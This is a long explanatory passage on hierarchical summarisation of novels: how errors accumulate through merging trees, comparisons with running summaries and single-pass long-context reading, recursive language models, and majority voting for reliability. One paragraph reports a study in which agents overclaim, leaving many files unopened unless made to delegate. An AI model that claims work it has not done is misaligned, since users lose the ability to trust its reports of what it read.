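The clearest example of a leaf misreading its chunk comes from *Pride and Prejudice*. Someone asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance. The leaf had only the passage, so it summarised this as asking for "her hand in marriage". Every node above the leaf then received the marriage proposal as fact.

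Some errors added details that were in neither the text nor the lower-level summaries. When Wu and colleagues changed the characters' names in a Harry Potter book, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with Voldemort. It also put characters from the *Hunger Games* trilogy into a summary of the prequel, where they do not appear.

Whole-book summaries got much lower ratings than the summaries from any single kind of task in the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to mistakes from every level accumulating in the final summary. That is probably right, but the ratings do not show how much each level contributed, or how much of the loss came from false statements rather than omissions.

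### Each summary judged against its input

The labellers judged the final summary against the book, but they judged summaries within the tree only against the text each node had received, which for a merging node meant the reports from the nodes below. The ratings of single tasks therefore measure something close to the per-node error rate e.

This rule also shaped the training, which rewarded each task separately. A leaf that kept the crack in the watch face got no credit if that detail explained Osk's refusal 31 chunks later. A merging node that repeated the false marriage proposal could earn the full reward. If it had guessed that the man wanted a dance, a labeller who saw only the reports would probably have marked the correction as an error. The training therefore did little to encourage corrections of inherited mistakes, and may have discouraged them.

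Wu and colleagues would have preferred each node to summarise its whole stretch of the book, using the lower-level summaries as an aid. Labellers could then have looked at the original text when those summaries were confusing or contradictory. They thought this approach might have reduced the accumulation of errors, but their models could not read enough text at once. It would also have complicated the software and made the labellers' work harder.

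### Training on the upper levels did not help

The team trained one version of the model on nodes from the entire tree and another only on the "first subtree", which is the first merging node and the 10 to 13 leaves below it. The second version's training covered only the opening 6,000 to 8,000 tokens of each book and one level of merging, yet it summarised whole books about as well. The last full-tree version of the 175-billion-parameter model was also noticeably worse than the one before it.

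One possible reason is that the labels became less reliable higher up the tree. The input summaries got worse towards the top, and labellers agreed with one another less when those summaries were incoherent. If the reports on the ferryman contradict each other, two careful people can easily disagree about which merged version is better.

The inputs also changed with every round of training. The model learned to merge summaries written by an earlier version of itself, but then had to merge summaries written by the updated version. This mismatch was greatest at the top of the tree, where the summaries had passed through the most nodes.

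The choice of training tasks may have mattered too. Leaves make up almost 90% of a tree but were only about a third of the tasks in full-tree reinforcement learning. The best full-tree model improved at the upper levels but got worse at the lower ones. Extra training on leaves, however, led to better-rated summaries at the first merging level, so better leaf summaries improved the summaries built from them.

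None of this explains why the last version got worse at every level. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation either and could not rule out a bug, so the result is only weak evidence that upper levels are inherently hard to train.

### Answering questions from the summaries

Wu and colleagues also had a separate model, UnifiedQA, answer questions from NarrativeQA using the tree's summaries. These questions favour a tree because they were also written from summaries. ROUGE-L scores each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shares, in the same order, with a reference answer.

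UnifiedQA scored 18.5 when given the root's final summary and 21.0 when given the joined summaries from one level below, so the last merge removed information that some of the questions needed. The difference may come from length as much as from another round of rewriting, because the final summary could have at most 384 tokens, while the joined summaries averaged about 720 on a different set of books. In either case, the root should answer from the reports it receives without summarising them first.

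A much smaller system that searched the books for relevant passages scored 32.0, so even the better of the two summaries left out a lot. GPT-3 with no summary got the best results at the time on every measure except ROUGE-L, apparently because it had memorised the books.

In a smaller experiment, the team told every node the question, and asked for either an answer or a summary of the relevant information. They then judged by hand how many of 100 questions they could answer from the final text:

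| Reports | Answerable | Partly answerable or inferable |
|---|---|---|
| General summaries | 10 | 12 |
| Question-aware | 29 | 8 |

The difference in the first column is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the authors did the judging themselves. They also noticed that many NarrativeQA questions seemed attached to the wrong book, so both trees could have scored higher with clean data.

Answering 30 questions about one book with a full run for each takes about 6,750 calls to the model. Using general summaries takes about 225 calls, plus 30 short ones to answer the questions.

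Later work has adapted the tree to the question. According to *DTCRS* (2026), a fixed tree contains many summaries irrelevant to any one question, which waste time and can interfere with the answer. Its method uses the type of question to decide whether a tree is worth building and, if so, builds one around the question. The benefit was clearest on harder questions whose answers have to be put together in new words.

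Longer summaries can also keep more of a story, but they do not always do so. In *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) had models summarise QuALITY stories at increasing lengths and tested how many questions each summary could answer. Below about 300 words, small models did about as well as large ones. Above about 500 words, the small models' summaries gained little, and GPT-4.1-mini's sometimes got worse as they got longer. Gong and colleagues suspect that the longer summaries contained contradictions or invented details. These summaries were not built as trees, but the result suggests that a higher message limit helps only if the model can use the extra length well.

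### Merging compared with a running summary

The main alternative to a tree is a *running summary*, in which the model reads the chunks in order and revises a single summary after each one. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on 100 recently published books, using GPT-4. Four proofreaders read the summaries without the books and marked whatever confused them. They marked 353 problems in the tree summaries and 840 in the running summaries.

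Merging produced fewer problems of every type except contradictions, which were about equally common with both methods. Most of the problems were omissions, such as when a summary mentions a "mysterious man" but never identifies him.

The proofreaders found the running summary more detailed in 83% of comparisons and the merged one in 11%. Their overall preferences were closer, at 54% for the merged summary and 44% for the running one, because some of them valued detail more than a clear structure.

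Chang and colleagues also varied the chunk size, which comes close to an experiment on depth. Their books averaged 190,000 tokens. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, a detail from the first chunk has to survive more than 90 revisions of a running summary, compared with about two for chunks of 88,000 tokens. For Claude 2, the larger chunks raised the share of sentences free of confusing passages from 79% to 91%. Merged summaries barely changed, staying at 90% to 91%. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because a tree has few handovers between leaf and root even when it has many leaves.

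However, with the larger chunks, Claude 2 left out important material from the beginning and middle of books, including the entire first generation in a family saga. This score does not capture such omissions because it covers only how well a summary reads. A summary saying that Osk refused because the river was too high would get a perfect score.

A later comparison found a smaller gap between merging and keeping a running summary. In *BookAsSumQA*, Miyazato, Wei and colleagues (2025) had models summarise 30 books with a focus on one genre at a time, such as romance or mystery, and then answer questions from the summaries. With GPT-4o-mini, merging scored 22.5 on word overlap with the reference answers, and a running summary scored 21.9.

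Merging scored 25.7 on books under 20,000 words but only 20.5 on books over 200,000. Depth explains at most part of this drop, because every summary had the same 300-token limit, so even a perfect summariser would have kept a smaller share of a longer book. On the longer books, searching the text for relevant passages did as well as merging. Searching also needed only one index per book, while merging started again for each of the 14 genres.

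### Giving merging nodes some of the original text

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried something close to the rule that Wu and colleagues had wanted. Each node sent up its summary along with sentences copied from the book. Merging nodes then used both, or in another version only the copied sentences. The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The first three columns come from a manual check of one novel. The last column scores, out of 100, how well the facts in the summaries matched those in expert summaries of 194 novels.

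| Method | Claims correct | Claims contradicting the book | Claims not in the book | Match with expert summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries plus copied sentences | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% | 45.6 |
| Plain merging | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% | 42.2 |
| One pass over the book | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 35.2 |
| Copied sentences only | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% | 23.5 |

The gain in correct claims comes from a single book. The percentages fit summaries of 22 or 44 claims, so the top two rows probably differ by only three or six claims. The smaller improvement across the 194 novels is better evidence.

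Copied sentences did badly alone because they use up the message limit. A few sentences of dialogue may take as much space as a summary of several events, and the summaries made only from copied sentences tended to give too much space to casual talk and descriptions of scenery. Ou and Lapata gave the merging nodes of a smaller model four times as much copied text, but the results still matched expert summaries much less closely than those of the method that used both copied text and summaries.

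Their method also restores only some of the book's detail, because each merging node chose its sentences from those that the nodes below it had already sent up. If the leaf for chunk 7 leaves the watch out of both its summary and its selected sentences, no node above it can recover the watch.

### Do false statements spread upwards?

Ou and Lapata introduce their method by saying that repeated merging can amplify invented statements, but they do not count such statements at each level. *RAPTOR* (2024) comes closer to such a count. It builds a tree of summaries over a text so that a question-answering system can search the summaries as well as the original chunks. The paper reports a manual check of 150 summaries from 40 stories, which found invented statements in six, or 4%. One of the six called two women sisters, which the text did not say. None of these inventions appeared in higher layers,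 and they had no noticeable effect on the answers.

This is evidence against the idea that every error reaches the root, but six cases are very few. Even if each invention had a 39% chance of spreading, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the six did. The inventions were also minor, and each summary was only 28% as long as the text it covered. Compression that drops a real detail, such as a watch face, can also drop an invented one, such as an imaginary sister. A wrong motive for the main character would be more likely to survive, because merging is meant to keep what seems important.

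RAPTOR also groups chunks by similar content instead of position. In the ferryman's story, this could bring the two watches together at the first merge. On QuALITY, however, it was only slightly more accurate than a tree that merged neighbouring chunks (56.6% compared with 55.8%).

*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) sorted the sentences of book summaries by whether they concerned a book's main points or its details. Invented statements were about equally common in both groups, and more common in sentences that matched none of the book's key facts. These are levels of detail within one summary, so the result doesn't show what happens from one merge to the next.

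*LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can spot false statements in summaries of texts from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. It describes how such errors change with length as largely unexplored. Its test set cannot show whether they become more common as texts get longer, because it was built so that half of the summaries at every length contain false statements.

Systems often shorten an AI agent's memory by summarising it repeatedly. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that if the original text is gone, errors should grow faster than in proportion to the number of summaries, because a stored mistake affects what the system looks up for the next summary. If the system can reopen the original, errors should stay roughly level. The paper adds that two widely used memory benchmarks do not measure this growth.

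A plain story tree lacks this feedback because the model reads each chunk independently of the other leaves' summaries. But nodes in Wu and colleagues' tree also received earlier summaries from their own level, so the false marriage proposal could have affected how the model read the next chunk.

Researchers may also have lost interest in measuring errors by level because models can now summarise a novel without a tree. In *Attention Flows* (2026), nine models summarised 150 novels, each in a single pass. The longest novel had 488,101 tokens, about 240 times as many as the GPT-3 model of 2021 could process at once.

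## Does splitting a long text help or hurt current language models?

Wu and colleagues built a tree of summaries because a novel did not fit in GPT-3's context window. Many 2026 models can read a whole novel at once, so a tree is now useful only if it gives better results than a single reading of the full text, or equally good results for less money.

### One pass over a whole novel

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,124 questions about 103 novels. The English novels averaged over 250,000 tokens and the Chinese ones over 320,000. Because models may have memorized famous books, the study excluded every question that any of four leading models could answer without the text. Each model answered the questions in three ways: after reading the whole novel, after receiving the three 512-token passages that best matched the question, and after running up to eight searches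 of its own, stopping when it judged the results sufficient.

Four of the models had windows of a million tokens:

| Model | Whole novel | Own searches | Three passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.6% | 60.6% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (with reasoning) | 72.5% | 53.6% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1% | 58.1% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 50.1% | 48.8% |

No model in the study got above 64.8% by searching, and three of the four in the table beat that when given the whole novel. GPT-4.1 mini gained nothing from the full text, so a long window doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. Accuracy also fell on longer books for all four except Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models came out in the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

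The whole-book tests by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, mostly agree, since GLM-5.3 did better with the full text than when it searched. But on the 37 questions they took from SagaScale, accuracy was 92% with searching and 76% with the full text, a difference of six questions. GPT-5.5's accuracy collapsed when it read selectively, but it gave its answer in the required format in only 21% of those runs. After allowing for this, Zhang and colleagues put its accuracy at 57%, about the same as with the whole book.

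A strong model may make almost no mistakes when it has the right pages. *Narrative World Model* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the chapters that contained the evidence, about 14,000 tokens, for 176 questions that each combined several facts from a story. The model answered all of them correctly, but it missed 18 when a memory system chose the material instead. For a model this strong, choosing the wrong text to pass on matters more than misreading short passages.

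The questions in these tests are mostly about facts, though. *Attention Flows* points out that a model can find the relevant passages in a novel and still fail to connect them. A good score doesn't prove that the model would work out why Osk refused to row the doctor.

### Three places to lose accuracy

So when should splitting help? The fullest answer is in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, by Xu, Zhu and colleagues, which gives exact definitions of the three kinds of noise mentioned earlier. It does this by comparing four scores, each between 0 and 1:

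| Score | Who writes the reports | Who merges them |
|---|---|---|
| S₀ | nobody (this is the score of the right answer) | nobody |
| S₁ | ideal readers, within the message limit | an ideal merging node |
| S₂ | ideal readers, within the message limit | the actual merging node |
| S₃ | the actual readers | the actual merging node |

Dividing each score by the one before it gives the share that survives each stage:

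ρ_task = S₁/S₀, ρ_agg = S₂/S₁, ρ_model = S₃/S₂.

The intermediate scores cancel when we multiply, so the share that survives overall is

ρ_system = S₃/S₀ = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model.

If the three shares are 90%, 95% and 80%, the system keeps 68% of the ideal score. *Task noise* is the loss in the first share, *aggregator noise* the loss in the second and *model noise* the loss in the third. Writing each loss as L = −ln ρ, where ρ is the share, turns the product into a sum, which makes the losses easier to compare as a text gets longer.

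The formula is true by construction, so it predicts nothing by itself. Nobody can calculate the three ratios from a final score either, because that would require ideal readers and an ideal merging node. Xu and colleagues instead infer which loss dominates from how the score changes with chunk size.

Their example of a task that needs care is finding the second smallest number in a long list. Suppose one chunk contains 3, 9 and 12, and another contains 5, 7 and 20. If each reader reports the second smallest number in its chunk, the merging node receives 9 and 7 but not 5, the right answer. If each reader reports its two smallest numbers, the merging node receives 3, 9, 5 and 7 and can find the answer. Xu and colleagues use a model as a *planner* to rewrite the instructions in this way before the work starts. The same rule would work in a deeper tree, since every merging node could pass on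 the two smallest numbers it received.

The example shows that it is not always clear which of the three losses an error belongs to. Xu and colleagues treat bad instructions as aggregator noise. But if the rule of one number per report were fixed, even an ideal merging node could not recover the answer, and the loss would count as task noise. The loss of the ferryman's watches is also hard to classify. A 100-word report on chunk 7 has room to mention a cracked green face, so someone who knew the ending could write a perfect report. The loss is task noise only if "ideal" means the best that someone who had read only chunk 7 could do.

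### When the single reader's loss grows faster than the text

Xu and colleagues prove that, for long enough texts, splitting gives a lower loss than a single reader if two conditions hold. First, the single reader's loss L must grow faster than the text's length T, so that L/T rises without limit. Second, each chunk, including its share of the merging, must add only a bounded amount of loss, so that the total loss from splitting grows at most in proportion to T.

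As an illustration, suppose the single reader keeps a fraction e^(−T²/20,000) of the ideal score and the split system keeps e^(−T/250), where T is the text's length in thousands of tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the single reader keeps 95% and the split system 88%. At 80,000 tokens, both keep 73%. At 128,000 tokens, the single reader keeps 44% and the split system 60%.

How much this proves depends on the conditions. If the loss grows in proportion to length, the score falls exponentially, so a system can win this comparison and still be useless on a very long text. The count of river crossings is an example.

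The second condition also raises a problem at the root, where the model merges the reports. With one level of merging, twice as much text means twice as many reports, and a model that gets confused by long inputs will eventually get confused by those. Xu and colleagues assume that the merging loss stays in proportion to T, and mention a hierarchy with bounded error as one way to achieve this. This is the best reason in their framework for adding levels, but they don't test it.

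Their own data support the first condition for some models and tasks. Llama 3.1 70B, asked to look up a value in a list of random pairs, was right 91% of the time at 64,000 tokens and 15% at 128,000, so its loss L grew 20-fold while the length doubled. GPT-4o made no errors on the same task at any length. When GPT-4o had to find a number by its rank in a list, its accuracy fell from 54% to 33% over the same doubling, and L rose from 0.62 to 1.11, which is less than double. Gemini 2.5 Pro's steady accuracy on novels of up to a million tokens in *SagaScale* doesn't fit the condition either. It is therefore worth checking whether loss grows faster than length for a given model and task before building a tree.

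### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

Xu and colleagues then tried splitting on six tasks, each with 128,000 tokens of input. They cut the input into equal chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, processed each chunk in a separate model call, and merged the results with one more call to the same model. The table compares the score from a single pass over the whole input with the lowest and highest scores across the chunk sizes. Scores are percentages correct, except for open questions, which use F1, and summaries, which use ROUGE. Both metrics measure overlap with a reference answer or summary.

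| Task | GPT-4o mini, one pass | GPT-4o mini, split | Llama 3.1 70B, one pass | Llama 3.1 70B, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in random pairs | 60 | 98–100 | 15 | 91–100 |
| Find a number by rank | 11 | 45–55 | 9 | 39–57 |
| Open questions | 23 | 22–42 | 56 | 41–63 |
| Questions with four options | 31 | 33–48 | 23 | 15–46 |
| Summarise | 13 | 8–15 | 19 | 16–28 |
| Name a masked speaker | 19 | 12–18 | 18 | 4–17 |

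Splitting helped a lot on the two artificial tasks, where a short report can hold everything needed for the answer. At finding a number by rank, GPT-4o mini scored 55% with chunks, compared with 33% for the larger GPT-4o in a single pass.

On questions and summaries, the gain depended on the chunk size. Llama scored 63 on open questions with chunks of 16,000 tokens, better than in one pass, but 41 with chunks of 64,000, much worse than in one pass. The best scores in each range overstate the benefit of splitting, because someone has to choose the chunk size beforehand. However, when Xu and colleagues chose a size for open questions and summaries by trying each one on only five documents, the resulting score matched the best in four of six cases and came within 4 points in the others.

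The masked-speaker task is the exception. The model reads a script with one character's name hidden and must identify that character, which it can only do from how the characters talk to one another across many scenes. Llama got 4% right with the smallest chunks, and its accuracy rose with chunk size to 17%, just under the 18% it got in one pass. All of these scores are low, so we can't infer from them how much splitting would hurt a model that does the task well. But the trend fits the theory, and working out motives like Osk's is probably more like this task than like the lookups.

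Letting neighbouring chunks share 1,000 tokens did little to help. With Llama and 16,000-token chunks, the overlap lowered the score on open questions from 63 to 54, raised the summary score from 24 to 25, and left accuracy at identifying the masked speaker at 7%. An overlap can keep a sentence whole when it falls on a cut, but scenes that are far apart still end up in different chunks.

Every run had exactly one level of merging (h = 1). Smaller chunks only gave the root more reports to merge, from 2 with the largest chunks to 128 with the smallest. The experiment therefore measures the effect of splitting, not of depth. Its models also date from 2024, and their single-pass scores are weak by 2026 standards. A score of 31% on four-option questions, where guessing gets 25%, is easy to beat.

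### Models that decide how to split

Many current systems let the model decide whether and how to divide the work, and an agent given that choice may not read everything. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) ran six models 1,200 times on collections of files, and either required them to hand substantial parts of the job to subagents or forbade it. Delegation raised the share of files the agents opened from 86.9% to 97.3%, and a measure of how deeply they read from 67.0% to 87.3%. These figures measure reading, not correctness. They suggest a benefit of splitting that is missing from the theory above, in which the single reader always reads the whole text.

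*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) takes the idea further by never putting the long text directly into the model's context. (This Zhang is not the one behind the whole-book tests.) The system stores the text as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest. The model writes code to search the text or cut it up, and the code can call a language model on any number of pieces, for example once for every line. The answers go into new variables, and the first model receives only short extracts of them. The run ends when the first model puts its final answer in a variable. The stored text works much like the pointers in Ought's design.

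Zhang, Kraska and Khattab varied how deeply model calls could be nested. At depth 0, the model can only write code. At depth 1, it can also call ordinary models. At depth 2, the models it calls can have environments and make calls of their own, and depth 3 adds another layer. This depth is a maximum that the model need not reach, unlike a fixed number of merging levels.

They tested this on *CodeQA*, which has questions about code collections of up to 4.2 million tokens, and on *OOLONG*, in which the model has to classify nearly every entry in a 131,000-token list and then combine the results. A variant, *OOLONG-Pairs*, has 32,000 tokens and requires the model to consider nearly every pair of entries. The average cost per question is in brackets.

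| Model and task | Plain model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) | 66.0 ($0.15) | 58.0 ($0.15) |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 58.0 ($0.51) |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 65.5 ($0.33) | 76.0 ($0.39) |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 ($0.13) | 66.0 ($0.18) | 56.0 ($0.92) | 54.0 ($1.88) | 44.0 ($1.65) |
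| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 ($0.06) | 43.5 ($0.32) | 48.0 ($0.61) | 26.0 ($1.03) | 32.0 ($0.80) |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 ($0.05) | 17.3 ($1.77) | 23.1 ($1.02) | 19.0 ($1.61) | 21.1 ($1.67) |

(In the GPT-5 runs, the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the calls below the root. Some CodeQA inputs were too long for the plain models, which explains part of their low scores.)

For GPT-5, the first layer of calls helped on all three tasks. Deeper calls clearly helped only on OOLONG-Pairs, where the score rose from 58 to 76 while the cost stayed between 33 and 39 cents. But that task has only 20 questions, and the costs varied widely between questions.

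Qwen3-Coder mostly got worse beyond depth 1. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab found that its programs often contained syntax errors. Once the models it called could write programs too, they made the same kind of error, and the failures spread. The per-node error rate explains this, because another level raises accuracy when that rate is low enough and lowers it otherwise. However, Qwen3-Coder improved from 45% at depth 1 to 68% at depth 2 on questions that required combining several documents out of 1,000.

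Like the problem of the two watches, OOLONG-Pairs depends on connecting distant parts of the text. But in OOLONG-Pairs, a model can reduce each entry to a label, and a program can then compare all the labels. With a novel, the labels that the leaves should record aren't specified in advance.

The model also has to choose a sensible way to split. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested the system on puzzles made of many interdependent steps. With GPT-5.2, it raised overall accuracy from 39% to 51% but lowered accuracy on the mathematics puzzles from 26% to 6%. When they added hints about how to break the puzzles down, overall accuracy rose to 66% and mathematics accuracy to 32%.

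### What happened when others tried recursion

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with other models and compared depths 1 and 2. One test was OOLONG, with inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. In the other, the models had to find a single phrase hidden in a long text.

| Model and task | Plain model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, hidden phrase | 100% | 85% | 70% |
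| Kimi K2, hidden phrase | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

Recursion was also slow. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per hidden phrase without it, 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 seconds at depth 2. It used fewer tokens at depth 2 (20,100) than at depth 1 (25,200), which Wang attributes to runs that crashed early or got stuck in loops. In one failed run, the model was supposed to find "magic numbers" in the text but listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics from memory.

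Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models overthink. The evidence is weak because each figure comes from a single run on 20 questions, so the drop from 85% to 70% is a difference of three questions. DeepSeek's 0% on OOLONG is also misleading, because the model had found the answers but wrote them out at length instead of in the required form. Its jump to 42.1% therefore doesn't show that recursion improved its reasoning. Kimi's results are more informative. It could already do the task in one pass and lost over 25 points when it had to work through code, though some of that loss came from badly formatted answers.

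Text length probably explains much of the difference from the original results. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) compared the methods on inputs from thousands to millions of tokens. On inputs below about 131,000 tokens, which fit comfortably within the model's window, recursion often did worse than the plain model. All of Wang's OOLONG questions were in that range, and so is the ferryman's story, at roughly 51,000 tokens.

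### Choosing passages instead of rewriting them

Deep trees are risky in large part because they rewrite the same material repeatedly. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) counts the rewrites when a model merges N chunks into M. Merging one pair at a time may rewrite the same material up to N − M times. A merging tree that roughly halves the number of chunks in each round limits this to about log₂(N/M). For 64 chunks merged into one text, the limits are 63 and 6 rewrites. A system that only selects passages doesn't rewrite the evidence.

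*Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents*, by Singh and Weems, describes a system in which a model writes a short recap of every chapter. For each question, the system picks three to seven chapters whose recaps match it in meaning or wording, searches those chapters for the best passages, and extends the top passages with neighbouring text up to a limit of 1,500 tokens. The answering model then reads these passages in the original text, not the recaps. A mistake in a recap can therefore send the search to the wrong chapter, but it can't put a false statement into the evidence.

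This system answered 81.0% of 179 QuALITY questions correctly, compared with 70.4% for an ordinary search for the five best passages. Using the full article gave 79.3%, which is not significantly different from the system's score. The system read only about a quarter as much text. The articles are short and have no chapters, so the system had to create its own divisions. Some of the gain over ordinary search may come from the neighbouring text rather than the hierarchy.

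The advantage disappeared on novels of over 200,000 tokens, where the two kinds of search tied. The differences by type of question are only suggestive, but the hierarchy was about 2 points better at counting occurrences and interpreting meaning, and almost 9 points worse on questions about settings. The answer to a question about a setting is usually in one passage, and going through chapter recaps first adds a chance to miss it.

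Singh and Weems also compared their system with RAPTOR's tree of summaries on finding the right chapter for 113 questions about five books. RAPTOR's summaries cover a lot of text but are vague about where things are. If a summary counts as a hit for every chapter it covers, RAPTOR found the right chapter 95% of the time and their system 84%. If it counts only for its main chapter, both found it 84% of the time, but only 20% of what RAPTOR returned came from the right chapter, compared with 28% for their system.

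Finding Osk's motive by selection would still be hard, because a search for his refusal returns the excuse in chunk 38 and not the watch in chunk 7.

### Depth with everything else held fixed

None of these experiments isolates the effect of depth, which would require changing only the number of merging levels while keeping the text, the model and the total budget the same. No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have done this.

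The runs of GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs come closest to comparing depths at equal cost, because their cost stayed almost level between depths 1 and 3. But the model chose its own splits, and the budget was not fixed. *TreeAgent* (2026) nearly matches budgets when it compares reading nested data along its own structure with reading it in plain consecutive segments. Following the structure gives better answers with 4% to 8% more calls and between 6% fewer and 4% more input tokens. However, the comparison varies where the text is cut, not how many times a model merges the results. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursion to a constant depth can do no more than one model that manages its own context, for instance by summarising. The proof concerns which problems can be solved at all, not how often a real model gets a novel right.

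The missing experiment would be cheap. It could use the four trees from the ferryman's story, with the same 64 chunks, the same model at every node, and different kinds of questions, such as counts, single facts and hidden motives. At the prices given earlier, running 200 questions through all four trees would cost less than $600. Raising each tree's budget to match the binary tree's, with the added money used for extra reasoning in the shallower trees, would bring the total to $760.

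## Can repetition and checking keep errors from accumulating?

Suppose three workers do each task in the tree separately, and a program passes on the report that at least two of them agree on. If each worker errs with probability e, independently of the others, exactly two of them err with probability 3e²(1 − e) and all three with probability e³. Even if workers who err always give the same wrong answer, the majority is therefore wrong with probability

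3e² − 2e³.

At e = 1%, this is 0.03%. In the tree with b = 4, the chance that all 85 nodes return correct results rises from 43% to 97.5%, so the count of river crossings is nearly always right. The number of calls triples, from 85 to 255.

The same 255 calls are enough to run the whole tree three times and vote once on the totals. But each run gets the right total only 43% of the time, so at least two of the three are right only 39% of the time. A strict majority is more reliable than a single voter only if each voter is right more than half the time, so the voting has to happen before errors accumulate.

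### How many votes does a larger tree need?

The table shows how often every node is right for trees with b = 4 and e = 1%.

| Chunks | Nodes | One worker | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 85 | 43% | 97.5% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4,096 | 5,461 | 0% | 20% | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 262,144 | 349,525 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 89% | 99.6% |

Each extra pair of voters divides a node's error rate by about 30, so a tree with 30 times as many nodes needs only two more votes per node. More generally, v votes leave an error rate of at most [4e(1 − e)]^(v/2). To keep the chance of any error among N nodes below t, it is enough to have

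v = 2 ln(N/t) / ln(1/[4e(1 − e)]),

which grows with the logarithm of N.

Voting in stages loses some of this benefit. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine workers voting together on a yes/no question with three groups of three, where each group reports only its majority verdict. By its formulas, if each worker errs 10% of the time, the joint vote is wrong 0.09% of the time and the staged vote 0.23%, because the staged vote counts a 2–1 verdict the same as a 3–0 one. If the groups report their vote counts instead, the result is the same as in the joint vote.

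### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

These figures assume that nobody makes a mistake in counting the votes. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, dropped that assumption. His basic part has three input wires, each carrying a 0 or a 1, and outputs the majority value, but it malfunctions with probability ε. If each input is wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability

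ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

This holds if errors on the three wires are independent and all three wires are meant to carry the same value. Otherwise, von Neumann could guarantee only that the probability of a wrong output is at most ε + 3η, and this bound rises with every level.

When the conditions hold and ε is small, repeated voting brings the error rate to about ε + 3ε². For example, parts that fail 8% of the time can keep a value about 90% reliable indefinitely. But if ε is 1/6 or more, each vote is less reliable than its inputs, and the value eventually becomes no more reliable than a coin toss.

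A machine also has to compute between votes. Von Neumann proved that three-input parts can carry out any computation reliably if ε is below 0.73%. His construction roughly triples the number of parts for each step in the longest chain, so a chain of ten steps needs about 59,000 parts. He called this impractical and then proposed a design that carries each value on a large bundle of wires.

Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact limit for tree-shaped circuits, in which each part sends its output to only one other. For parts with k inputs, where k is odd, it is

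½ − 2ᵏ⁻² / [k × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)],

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. This gives 16.7% for three inputs, which Hajek and Weller, in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, had already proved in 1991, and 23.3% for five. At or above the limit, no amount of redundancy in such a circuit can keep the output reliable as the number of inputs grows. If parts can share outputs more freely, the limit may be higher, but Evans and Schulman (1999), in *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, proved that it is at most ½ − 1/(2√k), or 21.1% for three inputs.

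The 1999 proof measures how much information about an input survives. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) gives a readable version. A part that fails with probability ε passes on at most (1 − 2ε)² of the information it receives. This is the square of the factor by which the advantage over a coin toss shrank in the yes/no question about the boat. Extra paths can compensate, but only if k(1 − 2ε)² is greater than 1, where k is the number of inputs to each part. The extra paths also make the circuit deeper. With four-input parts that fail 10% of the time, combining 64 inputs with 85% reliability takes at least four levels, instead of three with parts that never fail.

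A story tree has an advantage over these circuits because a program can compare short answers without error and give the result to all three workers at the next node. Three votes therefore only triple the work at any depth, and any error rate below one half is tolerable with enough votes. But the theory assumes that failures are independent and that each message is one bit with a single right value. Workers in a story tree can share a misreading, and their reports are text, in which an error can be an omission rather than a flipped bit.

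### A million steps without an error

Voting works extremely well when the task suits it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, handled each move. Each call received the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and returned the next move and the new position.

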